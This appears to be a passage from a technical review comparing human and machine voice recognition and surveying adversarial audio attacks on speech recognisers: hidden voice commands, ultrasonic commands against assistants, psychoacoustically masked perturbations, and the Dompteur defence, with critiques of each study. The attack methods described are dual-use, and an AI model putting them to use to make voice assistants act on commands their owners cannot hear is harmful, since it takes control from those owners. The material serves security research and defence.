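In a fair test, people and machines would judge whether two recordings have the same speaker, with the faint components deleted from one or both. Some of the listeners should know the speakers, because the 2019 attack was meant for phone calls between people who may know each other. The researchers could also retrain the identification service on altered sentences. This would take far less work than retraining a speech recogniser, because the service learned each voice from only seven sentences.

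### People and machines on the same voices

Most comparisons of people and machines use verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker. A system gives each pair a similarity score and accepts pairs above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off means the system wrongly accepts fewer pairs from different speakers but wrongly rejects more pairs from the same speaker. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the cut-off where these two rates are equal. Guessing gives an EER of 50 per cent.

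Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan (2020), in *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines*, compared 30 listeners with a neural network system of that time. The clips lasted about three seconds and contained women the listeners did not know, either reading aloud or chatting on the telephone. Listeners also rated their confidence, so each answer had a score like the machine's. The table gives the EERs for listeners who were native English speakers, for the machine, and for the two sets of scores combined.

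| Recordings compared | Native listeners | Machine | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read aloud | 7.0% | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| Both conversational | 15.1% | 19.9% | 11.2% |
| One of each | 20.7% | 21.8% | 16.4% |

People did better than the machine when the speaking style matched, but had no significant advantage when it differed. Some speakers were hard for people and easy for the machine, or the reverse. Combining the human and machine scores reduced errors, which is part of why the researchers conclude that people and machines approach the task differently. But combining two imperfect sets of scores often helps even when both are based on the same cues, because their random errors partly cancel out. The machine worked with recordings reduced to 8,000 samples a second, which contain nothing above 4,000 Hz. The originals had 22,000 samples a second, so if the listeners heard those, they had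 high frequencies that the machine lacked.

Machines have since overtaken people at this task. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on pairs of recordings of 100 American public figures. The pairs included real recordings, synthetic clones and blends of two voices. Listeners answered "different" 29 per cent of the time when the speaker was the same, and "same" 26 per cent of the time when the speakers differed. On the same labels, four of the eleven models tested had equal error rates below 2 per cent. The task was hard for the listeners because they mostly did not know the voices, could use any equipment, and heard pairs in which different speakers were matched for sex, age group and accent group. Still, the gap is so large that the best models must extract information that these listeners missed or used poorly.

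Tang and Groh also measured how well each model's similarity score predicted the share of listeners who heard the same speaker. The best model's score explained 43 per cent of the variation. Because listeners disagree among themselves, even a perfect model could explain only about 70 per cent, so the best model reached 61 per cent of the possible maximum. Its judgments matched those of the majority of listeners on 79 per cent of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73 per cent.

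People and machines respond differently to voice clones, which matters for security. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be different speakers in 41 per cent of responses. They made the same judgement about two separate real recordings of one person 31 per cent of the time, so cloning added about 10 points. When the models gave high similarity scores, listeners accepted synthetic recordings less often than real ones with the same score. Something in the clones sounded wrong to some people but affected the models' scores less.

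### Pitch, resonances, style and channel

Researchers have not found a fixed set of cues by which people recognise a voice. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* concludes that it remains unclear which acoustic information listeners use. Current automatic systems turn each recording into an embedding, a list of perhaps 200 numbers, and score two recordings by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Researchers can compare these scores directly with measurements of the sound.

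The best evidence for shared cues comes from *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models with 40 listeners. The listeners had rated 220 pairs of short phrases in Cantonese and English, spoken by ten bilingual women. The models' similarity scores correlated with the listeners' ratings at 0.34 to 0.57. Models and listeners both rated two recordings of the same woman as less alike when the recordings were in different languages. The models' scores were related most strongly to speaking rate, the first four formants and a measure of irregular vocal-fold vibration. For English pairs, pitch and the clarity of the voice's harmonics also mattered. The researchers describe these patterns as similar to those of human listeners.

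High frequencies also mattered. For Cantonese pairs, the strongest link (0.47) was with the balance between harmonics near 2,000 and 5,000 Hz. This kind of detail helps little in recognising words, and an attack on faint components could easily remove it.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Forty of the 220 pairs had the same speaker, and people and models can both notice that without agreeing about which different speakers sound alike. This effect can be strong. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a score recording only whether the speaker was the same correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.715. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of seven models by Liu, Babel and Zhu, which found no significant correlation with listeners under finer control.

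A correlation between a model's output and a cue does not prove that the model uses the cue. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could detect particular traits from a speaker embedding. The classifier detected vocal roughness with 87.5 per cent accuracy but speaking rate with only 60.2 per cent, below the study's 70 per cent threshold for concluding that an embedding contains a trait. The models that Xu's group tested may have responded to something that varies with speaking rate, or different models may encode different traits.

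Whispering offers a cleaner test of pitch, because the vocal cords do not vibrate in a whisper but the resonances remain. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports average EERs across 12 models of 14.8 per cent for pairs of ordinary recordings, 15.7 per cent for pairs of whispers, and 20.9 per cent when only one recording was whispered. The models varied widely, but on average they did almost as well without pitch when both recordings lacked it, and much worse when only one did.

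Similarly, when *InterBias-SV* compared recordings that had gone through the same compression software, the average EER was 24.6 per cent, the same as for uncompressed audio. *Acoustic compression in Zoom audio does not compromise voice recognition performance* summarises older research in which automatic systems usually did worse when compression differed between training and test, while a wider range of frequencies helped them. It also found that Zoom's compression did not harm people's recognition of voices. These findings make mismatch a plausible cause of the Azure errors, since that service learned each voice from intact sentences and then received sentences with a damaged phoneme.

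Speaking style can identify a person even after the sound of the voice has changed. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) tested software that disguises voices while keeping the words. One standard type of embedding, which mainly captures timbre (the tone colour of a voice), often failed to match a disguised speaker to the original. Embeddings that capture accent, rhythm and style were more successful. People can presumably use these cues too, and an attack that deletes faint components of the sound would leave most of these cues intact. Whether a system withstands such an attack may therefore depend on which cues its embedding emphasises.

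### Equally accurate machines that differ from people

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it processes voices as people do. Chen and colleagues trained five kinds of network with seven training objectives each and compared all 35 combinations with listeners' ratings of how similar two speakers sound, using only the 16,905 pairs with different speakers. Across the combinations, the correlation between equal error rate (EER) and agreement with listeners was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

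The training objective mattered far more. Some objectives teach a network to pick the right speaker from a list of thousands. Others, called prototypical, teach it to place each recording closest to the average of the same speaker's other recordings. One network reached an equal error rate of 1.47 per cent with either type of objective, but its agreement with listeners was 0.11 when it was trained to pick from a list and 0.41 when it was trained with a prototypical objective.

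To explain this, the researchers measured over how many independent directions a model spreads its speakers. If λᵢ is the variance of the speakers' average embeddings along direction i, the effective dimensionality is

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Four directions with equal variance give d = 4, and a single direction that holds all the variance gives d = 1. Across the 35 combinations, d and agreement with listeners had a correlation of −0.95, so the models that used fewer directions agreed better with listeners.

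The researchers then made one network use smaller embeddings. Cutting the embedding from 192 numbers to three raised agreement with people's ratings from 0.08 to 0.74 for the training objective that had matched them worst. But at that size, equal error rates rose to between 13 and 37 per cent, depending on the objective. The network had used the lost information to tell speakers apart, but its scores were closer to people's ratings without it.

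For voice identification, this result is closer to the 2019 hypothesis than anything in the Azure test. It suggests that machines gain accuracy from distinctions that have little effect on how similar two voices sound to people. It does not show that those distinctions lie in faint components, and judging whether two strangers sound alike is a different task from recognising a friend. The three-number embeddings had an effective dimensionality of 1.5, so their agreement with listeners may come largely from one broad contrast, such as the difference between men's and women's voices.

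A network's task also affects what it retains. Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, compared 43 general speech and audio models with listeners' ratings of similarity between speakers of the same sex and found partial agreement. After a general model was trained further to transcribe speech, its deeper layers agreed less well with listeners, probably because it had learned to suppress differences between speakers. A version trained further on speakers kept its agreement through all layers. In machines as in people, a faint component could therefore help identify the speaker without helping to recognise the words, so Abdullah and colleagues needed separate evidence for each task.

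### Silence as a cue to fake speech

Fake-speech detection provides a clearer case of a voice-security system using a cue that would mean little to a listener. It is a separate task from identifying a speaker, although a bank might use both to protect an account.

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined the dataset of the ASVspoof challenge, a competition for detectors of synthetic speech. They found that real and fake recordings tended to contain different lengths of silence. This difference was an accident of how the dataset was put together, but a model could learn it. Models given only the length of the opening silence classified up to 85 per cent of recordings correctly, with an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1 per cent.

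The researchers then trained and evaluated established detectors with and without the silences. For RawNet2, a neural network, the EER rose from 3.6 to 15.5 per cent when they trimmed the silence. With the silence removed, a network that analysed the speech did about as well as a model given only the length of the opening silence. Müller's group concluded that earlier detectors may have performed well partly because of this artefact in the data.

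Trimming the silence may also have removed legitimate evidence, because synthetic silence can lack the breath and room noise of real silence. The drop in RawNet2's performance therefore shows that silence helped it, but not that the length of the silence was the only property it used.

This experiment supports the reliance explanation better than the Azure test does. RawNet2 did much worse without the silence, even though it had been trained on trimmed recordings and so was familiar with them. Results from the models given only the length of the silence also showed that length carried information about the answer. Azure had not been trained on altered speech, and nobody measured how much the deleted components of a phoneme reveal about the speaker.

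## Commands that machines understand and people do not

Hidden voice commands reverse the deletion attack, which is meant to leave speech clear to people while making machines fail. They keep what a recogniser measures and destroy what listeners use, so a phone may carry out a command that its owner hears as noise. The idea dates from 2015, when Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Cocaine Noodles* whether an attacker could exploit differences between human and machine recognition. (Google's assistant often transcribed the words "cocaine noodles" as "OK Google", the phrase that activates it.) They imagined a loudspeaker in a lift playing a strange noise that makes a passenger's phone open a malicious web page.

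### Different waveforms with the same features

Each new frame of speech typically adds 160 samples, but a recogniser that uses MFCCs reduces the frame to about 13 coefficients. Many different waveforms must therefore produce nearly the same coefficients, and some of those waveforms may sound nothing like speech.

Part of the loss comes from dropping the phase. If a Fourier component is fₖ = a + jb, its magnitude is √(a² + b²), so any other a and b with the same sum of squares give the same magnitude. Two signals of four samples show the effect:

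| Signal | Samples | Magnitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| Spread out | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0°, −90°, 0°, 90° |

The first signal has all its energy in one sample, and the second spreads the same energy evenly over four. Software that keeps only the magnitudes gets identical numbers for both. Four samples last a quarter of a millisecond, so a listener would hardly notice the difference. Over a whole frame, changes that leave the magnitudes the same can smear a sharp pulse of the voice into a hiss.

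Playing a frame backwards also preserves its magnitudes. If yₙ = x_(N−1−n), the components of the reversed frame are

gₖ = exp(j · 2π · k / N) · f̄ₖ

where f̄ₖ is fₖ with the sign of its angle flipped. The exponential changes only the angle, so |gₖ| = |fₖ|.

Real frames overlap, so most samples have to fit the magnitudes of two or three frames at once, which leaves much less freedom than the example suggests. Using mel bands and keeping only 13 coefficients restores some of that freedom by discarding more detail.

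### Rebuilding speech from its features

Vaidya and colleagues computed coarse MFCCs of a spoken command and turned them back into sound. The coefficients leave out the fine detail, so the reconstruction uses noise in its place. The result is related to Shannon and colleagues' noise-band speech, so whether people understand it depends on how coarse the MFCCs are.

The researchers adjusted the coarseness by trial and error. Two of them listened to about 500 candidates each and picked 105, then favoured those that were difficult for paid online listeners. All the commands they selected worked on a Samsung phone running Google Now, Google's assistant at the time.

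People on Mechanical Turk wrote down what they heard, and each answer was scored by the number of phoneme changes needed to correct it. More than 95 per cent of listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly. For the altered version, the median answer needed as many changes as the phrase has phonemes. Answers included "cookie coo coo" and "I can't go back", though one person came close with "Open Google". The gap was smaller for longer commands, and people recognised a request to open Facebook more often than one for xkcd, a less popular website. Choosing clips because listeners fail to understand them exaggerates the gap unless the clips are then tested on new listeners, and it is unclear from the paper whether they were.

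Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the method with background noise in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), using an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4 with Google's updated recogniser. They told listeners that the recordings were of human speech and might have been altered, but did not tell them the words. Listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, and nobody heard both versions of the same command. Four of the researchers, who did not know which version each listener had heard, then judged whether each answer meant the same as the command.

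| Command | Phones, original | Phones, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked as intended. With "Turn on airplane mode", the phones' recognition rate also fell by 30 percentage points, so the reconstruction must have removed something that the recogniser used. Altering "Call 911" made it harder for the phones to recognise, but not for people. The researchers had expected this clip to be unintelligible, and suggest that Americans may recognise such a common phrase easily.

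Their second method requires full knowledge of the recogniser, and they used it on CMU Sphinx, the older open-source system. They computed a new sound to match the features that Sphinx's model associates with each phoneme, rather than altering a recording. They also made the phonemes unnaturally short because, unlike people, Sphinx is fairly insensitive to their length.

Sphinx correctly transcribed one of these commands in 82 of 100 plays in a quiet room, through the loudspeaker that the researchers had used to create the command. People wrote 377 transcriptions of the altered commands, and only one conveyed the meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for natural speech. In another test, listeners heard an altered phrase between two natural ones. Only 24 per cent tried to transcribe it, and the researchers concluded that most people did not think it was speech.

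### What listeners understand but cannot write down

Transcription is a demanding test, because a person may pick up part of a message without being able to write it out. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) used the Sphinx method to make new clips, mostly of familiar phrases. Their listeners transcribed at most 0.6 per cent of a sample of the clips correctly, so the clips were about as hard to transcribe as the originals. The researchers then ran experiments with 100 other listeners each, using easier tasks with two possible answers.

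| Task | Correct answers | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the real clip over the same clip played backwards | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase after one hearing | 69.8% | 40% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

The last column is based on the assumption that listeners either knew the answer or guessed at random. If they knew it for a share k of the clips, they would get a share k + (1 − k)/2 right, so k = 2 × score − 1.

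When Lepori and Firestone repeated the first task with Carlini and colleagues' own clips, people chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that people did not think the sounds were speech. But a listener could choose correctly without understanding a word, because natural sounds tend to start abruptly and fade slowly, and playing them backwards reverses this. The missing-word task is better evidence of comprehension, although the researchers built it from the 20 phrases that people had most easily identified as speech, and recognising one word could be enough to work out the answer.

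The sums, such as "six minus two", required listeners to understand more. Lepori and Firestone argue that a listener had to understand every word. This is slightly overstated, because someone who caught both digits but missed "plus" or "minus" could usually work out which of the two answers was possible. But catching only the operation would not explain the result, because people still got 67.8 per cent right on sums where the operation alone would point to the wrong answer.

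Participants in these experiments knew that the clips might contain English messages, and in the last experiment they knew to expect digits and simple arithmetic. The victim of an attack would not have these hints, so transcription without them is closer to what a victim would understand. The easier tasks better measure how much usable speech the sound still contains. By that measure, people and Sphinx differed less than in the original scores of almost zero and 82 per cent.

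### Twelve systems and no listening test

The Sphinx method took about 32 hours to produce one command and worked only on systems of that type. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues wanted a faster method that required no knowledge of the model. Abdullah also led the deletion study, which followed later that year.

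The researchers altered recordings in four ways, alone or in combination. They reversed short pieces of the sound, replaced phases with random ones, added high frequencies that recognisers filter out, and sped up the speech. They tested 12 systems, seven of them proprietary. Ten transcribed speech, including services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Wit.ai, and the other two were Microsoft voice identification services.

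The paper gives a success rate of 100 per cent for every phrase, which means that the researchers found at least one altered version that each system tested on the phrase transcribed correctly, not that every version worked. About 80 per cent of a smaller set of altered commands succeeded when sent as files. The researchers then played the most distorted successful version of each phrase through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone.

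| Recogniser | Correct after playing through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Bing) | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 |
| Kaldi-DNN | 4 of 4 |

Kaldi-DNN, an open-source recogniser, initially failed on all four recordings, so the researchers scored it on less distorted replacements. They suspect it failed because its training data contained too little noisy speech.

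They left out activation phrases such as "OK Google" because companies tune their assistants to recognise them. That tuning may also explain why the altered "OK Google" was recognised so much better than the other altered commands in 2016.

Abdullah and colleagues say that the models receive "virtually identical" features from normal and altered speech. The mathematics guarantees this only if the reversed piece is a whole frame, and the researchers reversed much shorter pieces. Suppose a frame of eight samples contains two clicks, at the first and fourth positions. Reversing each pair of samples moves them to the second and third, and the magnitude of the component with one cycle per frame rises from 0.77 to 1.85. The recognisers must therefore also have worked despite some change in their features, but none of them could transcribe speech after the researchers reversed it in extremely short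 pieces.

The researchers did not run a listening study. They argued that online listeners differ too much in age, first language, hearing and equipment, and that a small study would be "redundant and prone to error". They cited general findings about hearing, such as that people struggle with discontinuous sound, and chose the worst-sounding clips by ear. But such findings are not enough to predict how many words people will understand in a particular clip, and "Call 911" had already shown that researchers can misjudge one. Researchers can account for differences between listeners by having comparable groups transcribe the unaltered recordings, as Carlini and colleagues did. Lepori and Firestone cite this paper when they remark that some audio attacks do sound like speech. The 2019 results are good evidence that machines tolerate these distortions, but they do not show how much of the distorted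 speech people fail to understand.

### A mismatch in the other direction

A successful hidden command shows that people need some property of speech, in order to understand it, that a recogniser does not need. The hypothesis behind the deletion attack is that a recogniser needs some property that people do not. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a recogniser that used only part of what people use would be open to hidden commands without depending on anything that people ignore.

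If both claims were true of the same recogniser, the mismatch between machines and people would run in both directions. The two studies Abdullah led in 2019 both tested Sphinx, services from Google and Wit.ai, and a version of Deep Speech, so the claims can in principle be compared on the same systems. However, the noise tests in *Attacks as Defenses* suggest that many of the failures after deletion came from the gaps it left, which weakens the evidence for the second claim.

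The first claim has a similar weakness, because people can also fail when speech is unfamiliar. None of the hidden-command studies gave listeners practice, which might have removed some of the failures, as it does with sine-wave speech. To show that people need the destroyed properties, researchers would have to train listeners on altered commands and then test them on new ones. The phonemes in the Sphinx commands may be too short for practice to help much.

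Hidden commands also help to clarify the unfamiliar-input explanation. A sound can be very strange to a listener and still produce ordinary features, so there is little reason to expect the recogniser to fail on it. Speech with its faint components deleted may sound almost normal but produce extreme features. Unfamiliarity to a recogniser therefore has to be measured after feature extraction, not by how odd the sound is to a listener.

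Microsoft's voice identification services matched every altered recording to the right speaker, even though the researchers had distorted the recordings throughout. In the deletion study, changing a single phoneme was sometimes enough to make a Microsoft service name the wrong person. The two studies did not use equally large changes, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the kind of damage affects these systems more than how much of the recording is damaged.

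The tests of audible hidden commands described here used recognisers from 2015 to 2019. Many waveforms still produce similar inputs for Whisper, but its network might not transcribe noise-like versions correctly. Scrambling the phase might reduce wav2vec 2.0's accuracy more than Whisper's, because wav2vec 2.0 receives the raw waveform.

### Ultrasonic commands

Machines can also respond to ultrasonic commands, which people cannot hear at all. *DolphinAttack* (2017) describes how to place a voice command on a sound wave above 20,000 Hz. The microphone and its amplifier distort this wave, which creates new frequencies at the differences between the original ones. This recovers the command at ordinary speech frequencies. The researchers used this method to control several assistants, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and to change the navigation settings in an Audi.

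The recording that reaches the recogniser contains something close to a normal spoken command, and a person who listened to it would probably understand it too. The attack therefore reveals a flaw in the hardware, and the recogniser would be right to transcribe the words. Lepori and Firestone similarly regard the limits of human hearing as a superficial difference between people and machines, unlike a difference in how they process speech.

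Ultrasound itself is easy to filter out, as Abdullah and colleagues say of such attacks, but the filter has to act before the distortion occurs. Afterwards, the command lies in the same frequency range as real speech. *MetaGuardian* (2025) reports that filtering before the amplifier can help, but that changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice.

Ultrasonic commands appear to remain a threat. *MetaGuardian* still describes voice assistants as vulnerable to them, and *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) presents a new version that relies on the same distortion. *SUAD* (2025) sends the ultrasound through solid material instead of air, and proposes a defence that uses the microphone's distortion without interfering with the assistant. These papers date from 2025, so they cannot show whether newer assistants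 are better protected.

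## Changes too faint to hear, and recognisers trained without them

A loud sound can mask a quieter one, even at frequencies people can normally hear. Since 2018, researchers have used masking to hide a false sentence in a recording that sounds almost unchanged. These attacks are relevant to the strongest form of the 2019 hypothesis, that recognisers learn aspects of speech that people do not perceive at all.

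### Masking thresholds

In silence, a person hears a tone only if it exceeds a certain strength. This threshold is much higher for very low and very high frequencies than for those in between. A louder sound raises the threshold at frequencies near its own. The threshold stays raised for up to a few hundred milliseconds after the sound ends, while the ear recovers, and is also slightly raised for a moment before the sound begins. MP3 software uses a model of these effects to decide which parts of a recording it can discard. Attackers use the same kind of model to add sound where people are unlikely to hear it.

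Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate the threshold for each short stretch of a recording. They apply a Fourier transform to N = 2,048 samples and express the strength of each component s(k) in decibels:

p(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |s(k) / N|²

They then shift the scale so that the strongest component is at 96 decibels. This step in effect assumes a playback level, since a sound file does not specify one. Next they look for maskers. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, exceed the threshold in silence, and be the strongest component within half a Bark (a unit of frequency based on hearing). Each masker raises the threshold on both sides of its own frequency. Adding the effects of all the maskers to the threshold in silence gives θ(k), the level below which an added sound at frequency k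 should be inaudible. θ(k) is a prediction from a general model of hearing, so it still needs a listening test.

### Hiding a sentence

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. They had full access to its workings. They chose a false sentence and aligned its sounds with the parts of the recording that suited them best. They then calculated how to change each sample of the recording to make the false sentence more likely, and repeated this hundreds of times. At each step they reduced the changes at frequencies where little room remained below the hearing threshold.

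A setting called λ let the changes exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. The table gives results for speech after 500 steps. The WER measures how much Kaldi's transcript differs from the false sentence, so a low figure means the attack worked.

| Allowance above the threshold (λ) | WER against the false sentence | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
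| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The paper's headline success rate of 98 per cent comes from the 40-decibel setting, with up to 5,000 steps. With that many steps, every setting succeeded on at least 91 recordings in 100, including the one that allowed no added sound above the threshold. But the last row of the table shows that some added sound exceeded the threshold even at that setting, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

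Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser based entirely on neural networks. They made the threshold part of the quantity that their software tried to minimise:

ℓ = ℓ_net + α · ℓ_θ, where ℓ_θ is the average over all frequencies of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

Here ℓ_net is small when Lingvo returns the false sentence, and p_δ(k) is the strength of the added sound on the same scale as θ(k). An added component 6 decibels above the threshold gets a penalty of 6, and one below it gets none. The software first found a small change that made Lingvo return the false sentence. It then raised the weight α when the attack worked and lowered it when the attack failed, which gradually pushed the added sound below the threshold.

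The attack produced the exact false sentence for all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without a mistake, although its WER on them was 4.5 per cent.

### What listeners noticed

Schönherr's group asked 22 non-native English speakers to transcribe original and altered sentences that they heard over headphones in a soundproofed room. They got 12.59 per cent of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61 per cent in the altered versions. Nobody recognised any speech when the added sound was played alone. In a separate test, 27 listeners compared the recordings directly and usually rated the original as better. The changes therefore left the words intelligible but were often audible.

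Qin's group recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and gave each listener one of three tasks. The table compares their attack with the earlier Carlini and Wagner attack, which does not use masking.

| Question | Unaltered recording | Masked attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (Yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (Yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
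| Which of these two is the original? (Correct) | – | 66% | 82% |

In the unaltered column, the first row gives the rate of false alarms, and the second gives the rate of agreement when people heard the same file twice. Guessing would give 50 per cent in the last row. If listeners guessed at random whenever they could not hear a difference, they heard one in about 32 per cent of the pairs. Calling the changes imperceptible is therefore too strong, although people who heard only the altered recording rarely noticed anything.

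None of the masked attacks worked when the researchers simulated playing the recordings in a room, while Lingvo's word error rate on ordinary speech rose only to 15.4 per cent. The researchers could make about half of the attacks work despite the simulated echo, but 83 per cent of listeners then heard noise.

### Responding to a sound and needing it

These attacks prove that a recogniser can respond to sound that people barely hear or do not hear, but not that it needs such sound to recognise ordinary speech. They show that adding inaudible sound to a recording can produce a wrong transcript, whereas the reliance explanation predicts errors when the inaudible sound already in the recording is removed.

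A simple example shows how a system can respond to a component that it does not need. Suppose that a recogniser chooses between "yes" and "no" with the score

s = a + 10b

and returns "yes" when s is positive. The audible component a is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The masked component b varies at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and has nothing to do with the word. In natural speech, 10b is never larger than 0.1, so removing b changes no answers. But if an attacker sets b to −0.2 in a recording of "yes", the score becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the recogniser returns "no". Training on natural recordings would do little to reduce the weight of 10, because it causes no mistakes there.

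The recognisers tested in *DistriBlock* behaved somewhat like this. Small changes designed to cause errors ruined their transcripts, while deleting the faintest components of the audio at the same SNR did little harm. Researchers have since used masking to attack software that removes noise from speech, in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) and *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025). Researchers can settle whether a system needs faint sound only by removing that sound, not by more attacks of this kind.

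### Dompteur

Schönherr's group had suggested that training a recogniser on MP3 files would force attackers to make audible changes. Some of the same researchers tested a version of this idea three years later. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, trained Kaldi from scratch on speech from which they had removed the parts that people should not be able to hear. ("Dompteur" is French for "tamer".)

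Their filter compares each component S(n, k), at time n and frequency k, with the hearing threshold H(n, k) and sets it to zero if

S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ

With Φ = 0, the first filter removes only sounds that the hearing model predicts are inaudible. Higher values also remove faint sounds that people could hear. A second, band-pass filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

The training data were about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the test set was another 42 minutes. The table gives the WER for each combination of training and test speech with Φ = 0.

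| Training speech | Tested on ordinary speech | Tested on speech with inaudible parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.90% | 8.74% |
| Inaudible parts removed | 6.20% | 6.50% |
| Inaudible parts removed, band-pass added | 6.33% | 6.10% |

Filtering out the inaudible sound raised the ordinary recogniser's error rate by 2.84 points. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that the recogniser relied heavily on that sound. But the filter also leaves gaps in the spectrum that were absent from the recogniser's training data, so unfamiliar input could explain the rise equally well.

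Training on filtered speech reduced the loss to 0.60 points, or to 0.20 with the band-pass filter. At a normal reading pace, 42 minutes of speech contains about 6,000 words, so 0.20 points is about a dozen words. The researchers trained three models for each setting and reported the best, and differences this small could be due to chance. A recogniser can therefore transcribe these recordings almost as well without inaudible sound, even if the ordinary recogniser had learned to use it.

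Removing everything below the modelled threshold of hearing, without retraining Kaldi, raised its word error rate by only 2.84 points. If other recognisers respond similarly, the much larger failures in the deletion experiments must come mostly from the loss of sounds that people can hear.

Dompteur's stronger settings offer some evidence that faint but audible sounds help machines. Without the band-pass, the WER rose from 6.50 per cent at Φ = 0 to 8.05 per cent at Φ = 14. Unfamiliar gaps in the filtered speech are unlikely to explain the rise, because each model was trained on speech filtered in the same way. The sounds in those 14 decibels probably held some information about the words that the machine could not get elsewhere. People might need these sounds too, but nobody tested how well listeners understood the filtered speech.

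High frequencies had little effect on accuracy. With the band-pass alone, the word error rate (WER) was 5.55 per cent, slightly lower than with the full range. Keeping only 300 to 3,000 Hz, about the range of a telephone call, gave a WER of 6.40 per cent.

### How much louder the attacks became

To test the defence, the researchers gave an attacker complete knowledge of Dompteur, including its filters. The attacker tried to alter each of 50 recordings so that it would be transcribed as "send secret financial report". The table gives the number of successes and their average segmental SNR. A negative SNR means the added noise is stronger than the speech.

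| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The paper's main claim is that attacks had to become 24.33 decibels louder while the recogniser remained accurate. That figure is the difference in loudness between the masked attack on Kaldi and the two successful attacks at Φ = 12. The recogniser was most accurate at Φ = 0, but every attack still succeeded there and was only about 5 decibels louder. The researchers recommend a Φ of at least 12, which they say raises the WER by at least 1.82 points. At Φ = 14, with the band-pass, the WER was 7.83 per cent.

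Attacks were easier to hide in music. At Φ = 0, they succeeded on all 50 recordings, with an SNR 3 decibels higher than that of unmasked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. Removing inaudible sound did not by itself make these attacks louder.

In a listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of original and attacked recordings. The researchers found large differences and concluded that attacks on Dompteur are clearly audible. Their overall statistic is less informative than it looks, because each set also included the original and a deliberately worsened version, and these two alone would produce a large difference. The speech part of the test also used only two recordings, which must have been the only two on which the attack had succeeded at Φ = 12. Even so, −15.6 decibels implies noise with about 36 times the energy of the speech, which would be easy to hear.

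Dompteur's accuracy on unfiltered speech does not prove that its network learned to ignore inaudible sound, although Eisenhofer's group draws that conclusion. The recogniser in the example above was also accurate on natural speech, yet one masked component could control it. The original masked attack failed every time the group ran it against Dompteur, but the filter was on and removed the hidden sound before it reached the network. Repeating that attack with the filter off would test what the network itself had learned.

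The experiment covers one older type of recogniser, trained on a modest amount of clean, read speech. In noisy recordings, where much of the speech lies close to the masking threshold, filtering might remove more of what a recogniser needs. The hearing model may also have left some inaudible sound in the recordings.

### The 2019 retraining test

In an appendix to the first version of their deletion paper, Abdullah and colleagues also trained six small models, each to recognise ten keywords. They trained one on ordinary recordings and five on recordings from which they had deleted every component weaker than a set percentage of the strongest. They then tested all six on intact speech.

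| Discard threshold in training | Level relative to the strongest component | Accuracy on intact speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% |
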